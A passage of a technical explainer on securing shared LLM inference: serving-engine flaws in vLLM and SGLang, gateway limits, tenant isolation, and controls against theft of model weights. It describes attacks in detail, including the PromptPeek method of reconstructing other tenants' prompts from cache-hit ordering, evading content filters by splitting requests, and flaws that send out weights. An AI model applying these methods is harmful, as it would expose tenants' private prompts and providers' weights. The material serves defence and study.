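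Meta and Modular fixed the flaw by switching to formats that carry only data, and vLLM replaced the affected engine with a new default. NVIDIA required each message to include a code computed with a secret key. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) dates that fix to version 0.18.2. A data-only format is a stronger fix than NVIDIA's because an attacker who takes over a legitimate sender also gets its key. When Oligo published its research, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve had none.

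Attackers could exploit the vLLM flaw CVE-2026-22778 (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws) without access to an internal port. An error message about an invalid image revealed a memory address, which reduced the guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*. Combined with a bug in a third-party video decoder, this leak let an attacker run code on the server. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the flaw affected only servers with a video model, but setting vLLM's API key didn't prevent the attack, which also worked through the unprotected `/invocations` path.

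vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1 by removing memory addresses from error messages, but several response paths skipped the new step. NVD's *CVE-2026-54236 Detail* records that those paths kept leaking addresses until version 0.23.1rc0. This is a failure of complete mediation.

SGLang had the most security problems. CERT/CC published five notes covering 14 flaws in it between March and July 2026. *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (CERT/CC, 2026) and *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (CERT/CC, 2026) describe unsafe pickle deserialization in two more places. By July, SGLang's developers had begun to replace pickle, but it was still the default.

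The most serious flaw for a model's owner is CVE-2026-15978, which CERT/CC described on July 30. If the operator had set no API keys, anyone who could reach the server could make it send out all the model's weights. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to and including 0.5.15 as affected. A related flaw, CVE-2026-15977, affected operators who had set only the administrator's key. The server's information page returned API keys to anyone who requested it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15977* refers to a later patch for this second flaw.

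The table covers the two vLLM flaws and 13 of the 14 in SGLang. The other affects only a script for replaying crash data.

| Flaw | Component | Precondition | Fix | Boundary that would have contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM: CVE-2025-30165 | Messages between machines | Access to an internal port | New default engine | Closed ports; authenticated senders |
| vLLM: CVE-2026-22778 | Image and video decoding | A video model on the server | 0.14.1 | Decoder in its own process |
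| SGLang: CVE-2026-3059, 3060 | Messages in the multimodal and encoder systems | Feature on; access to its port | 0.5.10 | Closed ports; authenticated senders |
| SGLang: CVE-2026-5760 | Chat template in a model file | A malicious model file | 0.5.11 | Sandboxed template renderer |
| SGLang: CVE-2026-7301, 14890 | Multimodal scheduler; expert-parallel backup | Feature on; access to its port | None at publication | Closed ports; authenticated senders |
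| SGLang: CVE-2026-7302 | File uploads | Multimodal generation on | None at publication | Write access to one folder only |
| SGLang: CVE-2026-7304, 15971 | Custom output processors; debugging tool | Optional feature on | None at publication | Gateway that removes unlisted fields; closed debugging port |
| SGLang: CVE-2026-15974 | Links to images | Access to multimodal generation | None at publication | Image fetcher with no route to internal services |
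| SGLang: CVE-2026-15969, 15976 | Loading adapters and weights | Access to the loading functions | None at publication | Separate administrative interface |
| SGLang: CVE-2026-15977 | Server-information page | Only the administrator's key set | Later patch | Separate administrative interface |
| SGLang: CVE-2026-15978 | Sending weights to other machines | No API keys set | None at publication | Separate administrative interface; no outbound route |

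Operators can easily misjudge whether attackers can reach SGLang's multimodal scheduler. CERT/CC writes that the scheduler accepts connections from any network by default. According to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, the code accepts only local connections by default, but operators who follow SGLang's official guides open it to every network. An operator who read only the code would have thought the server was safe.

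### Three ways to protect internal crossings

A private network adds the least overhead. The provider blocks all outside traffic except to the gateway and loses no throughput. This would have kept outsiders from reaching most of the SGLang flaws in the table. It does little once an attacker controls a machine inside the network. At NEAR AI, the attacker moved from the inference server to an internal system behind a retired chat feature and downloaded account details of about 100 users.

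Authenticating internal traffic limits that sort of movement, because a captured engine can only do what the rules allow an engine to do. It also gives the provider more administrative work, mainly running the identity service and keeping the rules up to date. Encrypting traffic between the gateway and the engines adds little overhead, because at 50,000 tokens a second and roughly four bytes of text per token, all the answers together come to about 200 KB a second.

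The links between accelerators are harder to protect because they carry partial results for every token. PyTorch's software for these links omits authorisation for performance reasons. Most operators will therefore probably have to rely on an isolated network, as vLLM's developers recommend, ideally a separate one for each replica. Those who must encrypt the traffic can add IPsec or an encrypting proxy, though either will slow it somewhat.

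Neither measure stops an attack that arrives inside a permitted request. A tenant with a valid key could have sent the malicious video for CVE-2026-22778 through the gateway and over an authenticated connection. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists no workaround that meets the company's criteria, so its customers had to rely on the patch.

A separate process or machine for decoding media would have contained the damage. It takes a file and returns plain pixels. It holds no weights, credentials or other tenants' prompts, so an attacker who takes it over gains very little. The engine must still treat the result as untrusted and check its dimensions. The same machine can download images from links that customers supply, as long as it has no route to internal services. Otherwise a customer could supply the address of an internal service and have the provider's server fetch data from it.

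The main drawback is having to move the data. A 12-megapixel photo is 36 MB as raw pixels, which takes about 29 milliseconds to send over a 10-gigabit link. If one in ten of the example's requests included such a photo, the traffic would be 2.9 gigabits a second. Shrinking each image to the size the model needs before sending it removes most of this traffic. Using a separate process on the engine's own host avoids the network, but a flaw in the operating system could let an attacker escape from that process.

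Model files need similar precautions, since loading one can also run code:

- In vLLM before version 0.22.0, a malicious model file could do so if Python was in its optimised mode, which skips the kind of check that vLLM's developers had used, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-41523*.
- The Ollama memory leak also came from the code that reads model files. Version 0.17.1 fixed it.
- In SGLang, the danger was in the chat template, a short piece of text in the model file that sets how to format a conversation. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* explains that SGLang processed this template without a sandbox when it handled reranking requests.

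An isolated machine can open each new model file, convert it to a format that holds only numbers, and sign the result. The replicas then load only signed files. This adds little overhead because it happens once per release, and reading the example's 1 TB at 5 GB a second takes 200 seconds. But conversion wouldn't have removed the malicious template, because the engine needs a template to format conversations. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the CERT/CC note on that flaw, recommends a sandboxed renderer that stops templates from running arbitrary code.

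The example provider should use all three measures, but in different places. It can put the accelerator links on isolated networks and require certificates for requests and administrative commands. It should decode media in a separate process from the start, because every tenant can send files to the decoder. A provider can postpone the isolated loader if it serves only its own model, but needs it immediately if it loads models from customers or public websites.

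### Signs of a bypassed gateway

The best test is to compare the gateway's records with those of the engines. The gateway gives every request an identifier, and every identifier in an engine's log should match one in the gateway's records. In the example, a 1% gap would leave 86,400 requests a day unexplained. Retries and health checks also produce engine records, so they need identifiers of their own. An attacker who controls an engine can delete its log entries, so the provider should also compare the gateway's totals with network records from another machine.

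Other signs include:

- connections to an engine from any address other than the gateway's or the deployment system's
- calls to paths that the gateway never forwards, such as `/invocations` or `/pause`
- requests for `/server_info` without credentials, which Wiz lists as a sign of an attack on CVE-2026-15977
- API keys in use from unfamiliar places, or a sudden rise in inference requests
- new outbound connections from an engine's host

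The last of these deserves an immediate response, because a serving engine rarely needs to start a connection to the internet.

### What a gateway cannot judge

The gateway can confirm that a request came with the law firm's key, that the firm may use the model, and that the request isn't too large. Even when all these checks work, it can't determine what the firm's question means or what the model will do with it. A lawyer defending a client and someone who has stolen the lawyer's key might use identical words to ask how a particular fraud worked.

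A content filter can estimate whether a request is harmful, but it will block some legitimate questions and miss some dangerous ones. A caller can also evade the filter by rephrasing a request or splitting it into several that are each harmless alone. With enough permitted queries, a customer can collect the outputs needed to train an imitation of the model.

However, the gateway can limit the effects of any request. If the law firm only needs answers about contracts, its key shouldn't allow it to upload files for fine-tuning or call tools that send email. With those limits in place, it matters less whether the gateway interprets the request correctly.

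## Separating customers who share accelerators and caches

The law firm's request shares a process, a queue and a pool of memory with other tenants' requests once the gateway has forwarded it. The map of the example service has no enforcement point at the boundary between tenants, and the mechanisms that make sharing efficient also leak information between them.

### How batching and caching save money

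At each step, the serving engine runs the model once for the whole batch and releases the results. A request whose answer is already being generated adds one token per step, and a new request adds as much of its prompt as fits within the token budget. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) gives this budget as 2,048 tokens for vLLM's default settings on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Requests join and leave between steps, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one to finish.

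Batching saves money because the accelerators read the weights once per step, however many requests are in the batch. Each of the example's 20 replicas generates 2,500 tokens a second. If the model uses all its weights for every token, a replica working on one request at a time would have to read 1 TB of weights 2,500 times a second. With 100 requests in each step, it reads them 25 times a second.

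Batch size depends on memory. According to *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a KV cache takes up roughly 1 MB per token, though the figure depends on the model. An answer's length is also unknown in advance. If the engine reserved one continuous block of memory for the longest permitted answer, say 8,000 tokens, an average answer of 500 tokens would leave 94% of it empty.

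vLLM avoids this waste with a *paged* KV cache. It divides the memory into blocks that hold 16 tokens each, hands them out as an answer grows, and records in a block table which blocks belong to which request. An average answer then occupies 32 blocks, and these can be anywhere in memory. More requests fit, so the batches are larger.

Prefix caching goes further and reuses finished blocks. A token's keys and values depend on that token and everything before it, but on nothing after it, so two prompts with the same opening produce identical blocks for that opening. To find them again, the engine gives each block a lookup key, using a hash function H:

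- first key = H(first 16 tokens)
- each later key = H(previous key, next 16 tokens)

When a prompt arrives, the engine computes its keys in order, looks them up, and stops at the first one that is missing. It reuses the blocks up to that point and computes the rest. Suppose the law firm sends a 10,000-token contract, then sends it again a few minutes later with a different question at the end. The engine finds all 625 blocks of the contract and processes only the question. Sun and Xiao report that providers keep such blocks for about five minutes to 24 hours.

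These keys contain nothing about who sent the prompt, as *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out. Any tenant whose prompt has the same opening will reuse the same blocks.

The separation between tenants who share accelerators and caches can fail in three ways, which require largely different defences. A bug can expose one tenant's data to another, an attacker who controls the engine can direct one tenant's request to another's memory, and an ordinary tenant can learn about other tenants' prompts from response times.

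### Disclosure through a bug

In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles and histories of other people's chats. The cause was a bug in a caching system, as *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts. That cache held conversation data for the website, not a model's keys and values, but any cache that serves many customers can likewise return one customer's entry to another without being attacked.

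A missing permission check can also expose one customer's conversation to another. llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models on ordinary computers, can save a conversation's state to disk and restore it if the operator turns this feature on. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* tested the feature with two tenants who each had a valid API key. Tenant A saved a conversation that contained a random secret, and tenant B asked the server to restore it. This worked in all 200 trials, 50 on each of four models, because the server checked that B's key was valid but not whether the conversation belonged to B.

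B then asked the model to continue the restored conversation. The models repeated A's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Two did so every time, one in half its trials, and one only once in 50. A's conversation is exposed even when the model doesn't repeat the secret, because B has already loaded it. The server needs to record who owns each saved conversation and check on every request that the caller is the owner, which is another application of complete mediation.

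Prompts also stay in memory longer than operators might expect. The same study ran 12 tenants one after another through a single server process, then took a snapshot of the process's memory. The snapshot contained readable text from 11 of the 12, in 110 copies. The software copies a prompt each time it parses or reformats it, and freeing the memory doesn't erase those copies. A patch that wiped the KV cache and some of the buffers reduced the readable text from 10.8 MB to 3.35 MB, but the memory still held text from 11 tenants. Wiping the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. Moving part of the model's work to a GPU didn't remove the copies from the host's memory either.

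A tenant can't normally read this memory through the API, but a flaw like the Ollama memory leak would expose old prompts along with current ones. The copies were gone from the process's memory after the server stopped, so regular restarts would limit how much history an attacker could find. For the example service, each restart reloads 1 TB of weights, unless the engine handles text in a separate process that can restart alone.

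The study's logging and network tests had more reassuring results. Neither Ollama nor LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, sent prompts off the machine, and Ollama made no attempt to connect to the outside in 205 runs on an isolated network. Ollama also left no prompts in the files the researchers examined. By default, LM Studio wrote prompts to a plain-text log, where they remained days later and any other program running under the same user account could have read them. Turning off one setting and restarting LM Studio stopped the logging.

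### Redirection by a captured engine

An attacker who can run code inside the engine can expose one user's cached data to another, even if the cache itself has no bug. Shi and colleagues demonstrated this on vLLM with CVE-2025-24357, a flaw that allowed remote code execution in versions before 0.8.0. They replaced the function that looks up a request's block table with one that always returned the first request's blocks. When two test users, Alice and Bob, sent greetings with their own names at the same moment, both got a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

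The programs that ran on the accelerator, called *kernels*, were genuine, but they read from the wrong addresses because the engine gave them those addresses. Security researchers call this a confused-deputy attack because a trusted component misuses its authority on someone else's instructions. Encrypting the host's memory wouldn't have prevented it, because the data leaked inside the accelerator.

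Shi and colleagues' defence is GIFT, short for GPU Information Flow Tracking. It relies on two features of model serving. The software on the host's main processor decides where data should go but hardly ever needs to read it, so it can work with encrypted data. The kernels are fixed in advance and contain few branches, so engineers can work out beforehand which inputs affect which outputs. A request then goes through these steps:

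1. The user's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts each one with a key that only the user and a small trusted program, the monitor, possess. Each token gets some random padding, so that the same word doesn't look the same twice.
2. The engine queues and batches the encrypted tokens as usual.
3. To run a kernel, the engine has to ask the monitor, and must state whose data is in the batch. The monitor decrypts the data with those users' keys. If the engine has lied about the owner, the decryption fails.
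4. The monitor applies that kernel's flow rule, and refuses to launch the kernel if it would mix two users' data.
5. The monitor encrypts each result with its owner's key before returning it to the engine.

A flow rule is short. For example, one kernel adds the same list of model parameters to every row of a table, where each row belongs to one user. The monitor checks that the list is part of the model, looks up the owner of each input row, and records the same owner for the matching output row. This takes 201 operations for 100 rows. Older methods, which track every number through every instruction, would take 3.5 million operations for the same 100 rows if each held 5,000 numbers.

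The monitor keeps its own copy of the block tables for the kernel that reads the KV cache. In the Alice and Bob attack, it would detect that Bob's request was about to read Alice's blocks and prevent the read. It also controls the order in which kernels use the same memory, because otherwise a background transfer could overwrite Alice's blocks with Bob's data just after the monitor had checked them.

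GIFT slows serving only slightly because the monitor makes these checks while the accelerator is busy with earlier kernels. It reduced throughput by up to 4.1% on vLLM and 2.3% on another engine, DistServe. A second version, GIFT-CC, runs the monitor and the model in protected hardware so that the machine's operator can't read the data. It reduced throughput by up to 6.7% in ordinary use and 10.7% with speculative decoding, which generates several tokens at once. Most of that loss came from the protected hardware, and throughput was never more than 2.4% below that of the same engine on protected hardware without GIFT. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters. If these figures held for a trillion-parameter model, the example provider would need one extra replica for GIFT and up to three for GIFT-CC.

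The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, while vLLM and its dependencies have 3.6 million. The monitor is small enough to meet Anderson's third requirement, complete analysis and testing. The rest of GIFT's trusted computing base is too large, because it includes the accelerator's 1.4-million-line driver and, in the basic version, the hypervisor that isolates the monitor from the engine.

GIFT has other limits. Engineers have to write the flow rules largely by hand, then check them with a tool that explores every path through a kernel. Shi and colleagues have written and checked rules for 29 families of kernels, which is enough for the common models, but each new kind of kernel needs a rule before anyone can use it. Also, a gateway without the users' keys can't filter encrypted prompts.

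GIFT also seems incompatible with ordinary prefix caching. Its random padding makes identical prompts look different, so an engine that searches for matching openings won't find any, and Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features active in their tests. A provider that now saves a lot by reusing prefixes would therefore lose more than 4%.

Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude side channels, which leak information through something other than the data itself, such as timing. They leave those to other defences.

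### What response times reveal

When the engine finds a prompt's opening in the cache, the first token of the answer arrives sooner. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* measured this with 50 cached and 50 uncached prompts on each of four models. On one of them, the first token took 318 milliseconds with a cached prompt and 2,998 with an uncached one. The two sets of times were completely distinguishable on every model, even over a real internet connection.

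An attacker with an ordinary account can therefore send a guess and time the answer. If the law firm is negotiating a contract, the other side has the same draft and could send it to the service to find out whether somebody had recently put it through the model. The other side would need to match the exact opening of the firm's request, including any instructions the firm's program places before the contract.

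Wu and colleagues' attack, PromptPeek, reconstructed prompts one token at a time rather than only confirming guesses. It uses the order in which answers come back, because SGLang could be set to serve the requests with the longest cached opening first. Suppose the victim's prompt begins "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker already knows the first three words. The attacker sends a group of identical dummy requests that continue those words with an unlikely symbol, then requests that continue them with candidate words ("a", "an", "the"), then more dummies. The dummies soon have a cached opening of four tokens. The correct candidate, "an", also matches four, so its answer comes back between the two groups of dummies. The wrong candidates match only three and come back last. The attacker adds "an" to the known text and repeats the process.

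On one GPU running a 13-billion-parameter model, Wu and colleagues report these success rates:

- 99% for recovering what a user had typed into a known template, in full or in part
- 98% for recovering a template when the attacker knew the user's input
- 95% with no prior knowledge

An attacker who knew the template could learn a user's sex, age, height and weight with 60 requests. However, the users were simulated, and each sent only 40 requests every three hours. Heavier traffic fills the memory sooner, so the engine discards the victim's blocks before the attacker has finished. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers and to OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. When they published, ByteDance had acknowledged it, and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

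In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for the attacker's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. Testing a chat model cost at most $8.44.

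A timing test detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for a model that turns text into numerical representations for searching. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. At least one more provider, DeepSeek, had a cache that the test failed to detect.

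Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts token by token and failed. They couldn't reliably tell whether one more token was cached, and they couldn't repeat a measurement, because sending a guess adds it to the cache. PromptPeek avoided the first problem by using the order of answers, which is a much clearer signal than a timing difference of a few milliseconds over the internet. An operator who uses longest-match scheduling with a shared cache should therefore worry about reconstruction, while one who serves requests in order of arrival should worry mainly about confirmed guesses.

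After Gu and colleagues contacted them, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. According to Sun and Xiao, by October 2026 commercial APIs limited each cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

### Why hiding the speed-up doesn't work

Sun and Xiao show that a provider can't hide a cache hit by delaying the answer until it looks uncached, because the time saved also lets every request waiting in the queue finish sooner. When a prompt's first 1,024 tokens were in the cache, each of 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. Gu and colleagues had suggested the delay as a possible remedy, and it would still save the provider the computation.

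An attacker can therefore ignore the answer to its guess and watch the other requests it sends before and after. Sun and Xiao sent a burst of one-token requests on each side of a guess and counted the steps in which they finished. Their score for the attack is the rate at which it reports "cached" for cached text minus the rate for uncached text, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With realistic traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

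Random delays work badly too. To reduce the score to 0.1, the delays had to average 9 to 16 times the time saved, or between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per answer. Sun and Xiao also prove that any benefit a tenant can notice from other tenants' cached text also reveals something about that text. If the provider allows no leakage, tenants gain nothing from each other's text.

Sun and Xiao tested the attack on their own servers but not on any commercial service. With four servers behind a router, its score for a 1,024-token text fell to between 0.60 and 0.71. Even a very accurate test produces false alarms when most guesses are wrong. If one candidate in 1,000 is cached, Sun and Xiao can guarantee only a 14% chance that a positive answer is right. The attack is most dangerous when the attacker, like the other side in the law firm's negotiation, has a short list of likely texts.

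### Giving each tenant its own cache keys

Sun and Xiao recommend separating the caches instead. vLLM accepts a *salt*, an extra value that goes into the hash of the first block:

- first key = H(salt, first 16 tokens)

Every later key depends on the first, so two tenants with different salts never find each other's blocks, even if their prompts are identical. The engine needs no other change.

The gateway should set each tenant's cache salt. If tenants could choose their own, an attacker who guessed another tenant's salt could share that tenant's cache. The gateway can delete any salt that arrives with a request and compute its own from the tenant's identity and a secret.

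One salt per account may be too coarse. A reseller sends many customers' requests through a single account, and the law firm may have two clients whose files it must keep apart. Only the reseller or the firm knows where those boundaries are, so the gateway could accept a label from the tenant, such as a client number, and include it in the computation. A tenant can then divide its own cache more finely but can't reach anyone else's.

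Salting also gives this boundary an audit point. If the engine stores the tenant's identity with each block, it can compare that identity with the requester's on every cache hit. Any mismatch is a bug or an attack. Salting doesn't hide load, because tenants still share a queue and each can tell roughly how busy the others are.

### What a lost common prefix costs

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches reduce efficiency. Gu and colleagues expected them to keep many of the benefits of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. According to *CachePrune* (2026), separate caches lose most of the efficiency gain. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of fully isolated caches when tenants share cache entries only for text that seems harmless. However, any text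 the system classes as harmless stays open to timing attacks.

The answer depends mostly on how much text the tenants have in common and how the provider routes their requests. Suppose the example provider puts the same 1,024 tokens of instructions in front of every prompt, each replica discards cached blocks after five minutes, and the service receives 30,000 requests in that time. Sun and Xiao measured 68 milliseconds to process a prefix of this length with a small model on one GPU. A trillion-parameter model on larger hardware would take a different time, but the ratios between the rows would be the same.

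| Arrangement | Times the service processes the prefix in five minutes | Share of all replicas' time | Copies in each replica's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cache for all tenants | 20 (once per replica) | 0.02% | 1 (about 1 GB) |
| Separate caches, each tenant always on the same replica | 400 (once per tenant) | 0.5% | 20 (about 20 GB) |
| Separate caches, requests spread over all replicas | Up to 8,000 (once per tenant on every replica) | Up to 9% | Up to 400 (about 400 GB) |
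| No prefix caching | 30,000 | 34% | 0 |

Separate caches add little overhead if the provider sends each tenant to a fixed replica, but a lot if it doesn't. The memory may matter more than the time, since 400 GB of duplicate instructions would leave much less room for requests in progress. A longer prefix increases the overhead. At 4,096 tokens, which took about 300 milliseconds, the share of time rises to 2% in the second row and 40% in the third. Keeping blocks for an hour instead of five minutes would divide these shares by 12. With fixed routing, one busy tenant can overload a replica while other replicas sit idle, so the provider needs a way to move tenants.

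The provider can also keep sharing this prefix. Everyone knows that every request begins with it, so a cache hit on it reveals nothing about any tenant. The engine would have to start salting at the first block after the instructions, and no tenant's text could come before that point.

### Choosing a degree of separation

| Arrangement | Leak it closes | What tenants still share | Cost in the example |
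|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cache | None | Cache, engine, queue and hardware | None |
| Per-tenant cache keys | Timing attacks on other tenants' cached text | Engine, queue and hardware | 0.5% to 9% of computing time for a 1,024-token common prefix, plus memory |
| Monitor that tracks ownership, such as GIFT | Redirection by a captured engine | Queue, accelerators and their drivers | 4% to 10.7% of throughput, and probably prefix caching |
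| Dedicated replicas | Bugs and attacks inside another tenant's engine; timing in the shared queue | Host machine, if it runs several replicas; network | 400 replicas instead of 20 |
| Dedicated machines | Attacks that escape from an engine to its host | Gateway, network, weight storage, administrators | 400 replicas, with no sharing of spare capacity on a machine |

The last two rows are almost the same for a model the size of the example's. Eight accelerators with 141 GB of memory each hold 1.13 TB, barely more than the weights take up, so one replica would probably need more than one eight-accelerator machine. The distinction matters for small models, because a single machine can run several copies for different tenants. A flaw in the host's operating system would then put all of those tenants at risk.

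Dedicated replicas are expensive because they would be idle most of the time. The average tenant in the example uses 125 tokens a second, 5% of what a replica delivers. Few customers would pay 20 times as much to avoid sharing, so a provider can reserve the option for those who need it. If ten of the 400 tenants bought their own replicas, the provider would need 50% more hardware and could charge those ten for it.

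Per-tenant cache keys should be the default for everyone else, because they prevent the leak that any customer can exploit without breaking in. GIFT deals with a rarer but worse event, an attacker taking over the engine. It is still a research system, so for now most providers have to rely on quick patching and the controls around the engine.

A dedicated replica also needs protection from routing errors at the gateway. If another tenant's request reaches the law firm's replica, the replica will answer it, and the two tenants will be sharing an engine again. The replica should therefore check the tenant's identity in the gateway's signed statement and refuse any request that isn't from the firm.

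## Keeping model weights inside a restricted zone

Dedicated replicas protect tenants from one another but leave the weights more exposed, because a thief needs to copy the weights from only one replica. With one replica for each tenant, the example service would keep 400 full copies of the weights in accelerator memory instead of 20.

Any copy of the weights used for computation has to be readable, since computing on encrypted weights is still too slow. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a guide to its protected serving machines, places any component that can read the decrypted weights inside the trust boundary. A *weight enclave* extends that idea to a whole installation, as a restricted zone that contains every system able to read the weights and as little else as possible.

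### What belongs inside

In the example, the enclave holds the 20 replicas, the weight storage, the weight-release service and the links between accelerators. The gateway, the media decoder, billing and monitoring stay outside because none of them needs the weights. The backup needs its own enclave unless it stays encrypted with a key held elsewhere.

An operator can't easily make the restricted zone smaller than one replica of the model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks between accelerators have no points for inspecting or blocking traffic. It also found that widely used security standards don't define weights as critical data, so an operator could pass an audit without listing them.

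The enclave only helps if no readable copies of the weights exist elsewhere. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on security for AI companies, said in a talk published by FAR.AI that researchers at those companies sometimes still have weights on their laptops. A list of controls from RAND, a US research organisation, requires secure servers instead of local devices.

### RAND's five security levels

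Most current discussion of weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies
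- SL5: most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority

RAND assigned a set of measures to each security level. At SL3, an organisation reduces the number of people who can read the weights and restricts how software can reach them. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on the rate of output, because RAND does not trust software or general-purpose hardware at critical points at this level. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when the organisation is using them in production. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

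The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They argued most heatedly about output limits. Some considered these extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

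Opinions differ on how many staff should have access to model weights. Some insist that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts that number to the low tens, while others call such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND points out that most jobs don't require the ability to read the whole file. A researcher testing the model's answers can send prompts through a narrow interface, as a customer does. Hundreds of people can then use the model while very few can copy it, which makes the dispute over numbers less important.

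### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted rules for part of the top security level, SL5. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The March 2026 draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare, because the goal is to enable AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also defines the weight enclave and sets rules for it.

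Code runs in an enclave only if the organisation has tested and signed it, and the accelerators check the signatures themselves. Engineers can't open an interactive coding session there. An attacker might still combine approved operations into something harmful, for example by using one that copies a block of memory and another that sends a block to the gateway. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies: firmware that allows operations only in an approved order, or larger units of code that engineers have checked as a whole. Neither is ready for general use. Signatures also don't protect against mistakes in approved code. The serving-engine flaws in vLLM and SGLang were in genuine releases, which an operator would have signed.

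Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest of five staff clearances. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, and cryptography can enforce it if each person holds only part of a key. The example provider can't require two people for every load, because a replica that crashes has to reload its weights at any hour without waiting for their approval. The weight-release service can approve those loads automatically for machines that prove which software they are running. Two people would then have to approve any change to the service's rules and any export of the weights.

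The draft's enclaves sit within a larger network that has no outside connections. A public service can't copy that, but it can remove every general route out of the enclave. A replica may answer the gateway and send records to one log collector, and the network drops all other traffic. These rules would have blocked outbound transfers through the SGLang flaw, which let callers make a server send out its weights.

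Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave. An attacker who controls a host can switch off a limit enforced by the host's own software, but can't speed up a physically slow link. Thiergart and colleagues treat the hardware limit as the last barrier, which still holds when every other control has failed and nobody has noticed the theft.

Each enclave occupies a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Data too large for the output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. If the example provider opened a second data centre, a courier would have to carry the 1 TB there, and again for each new version of the model. This would be inconvenient for serving, but it could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would constantly have to exchange large amounts of data.

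Thiergart and colleagues leave many questions open. They haven't set a figure for the output limit. They don't know whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, or whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state attacker. Work on the lower levels continues too. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop listed a talk on the draft and another on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026).

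The draft's main limitation for a public service is its scope. The network it describes has no publicly accessible components, and it is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. The example service could adopt most of the enclave rules but could not comply with the standard.

### A data centre built only for inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies SL5 to serving. The design divides the facility into strictly separated parts and connects them with *data diodes*, links that carry data in only one direction. In an optical diode, for example, one side has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, so no software fault can send anything back.

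A serving system needs one diode, or one-way link, to carry prompts in and another to carry answers out. Nothing can leave through the prompt link, but answers can still carry stolen data, so the outgoing link needs other controls. Ordinary internet protocols don't work over a diode because they need the receiver to confirm each delivery. RAND's design uses special protocols between its parts and relies on formal verification, a mathematical proof that an implementation follows its specification. Formal verification is practical only for a small protocol, which is one reason the design keeps features to a minimum.

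RAND now believes that operators could build such centres with proven technologies, although in 2024 it had called SL5 impossible. The two positions are compatible because the new design, like Comer and Young's plan, fixes the software, admits few people and limits connectivity. RAND says these constraints limit general use, and it recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A provider that updates its serving engine every week could not work this way.

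### What Anthropic has deployed

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the controls Anthropic introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. "ASL-3" is a level on the company's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. The controls are meant to stop most non-state attackers, and Anthropic explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who target the company.

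Anthropic announced that it had "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold model weights, but gave no figure for the limit on outbound data. It expected the limit to become low enough over time that an attacker would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. An early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. It described most of its other new controls as established practice at security-conscious organisations, and this one as more specific to protecting weights.

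An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The company also blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices and requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls.

Security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft the following year. That shows interest in stricter rules, but contributors don't necessarily endorse all of the draft, according to its acknowledgements, and their involvement isn't evidence that either company has built a weight enclave.

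### How long a theft takes

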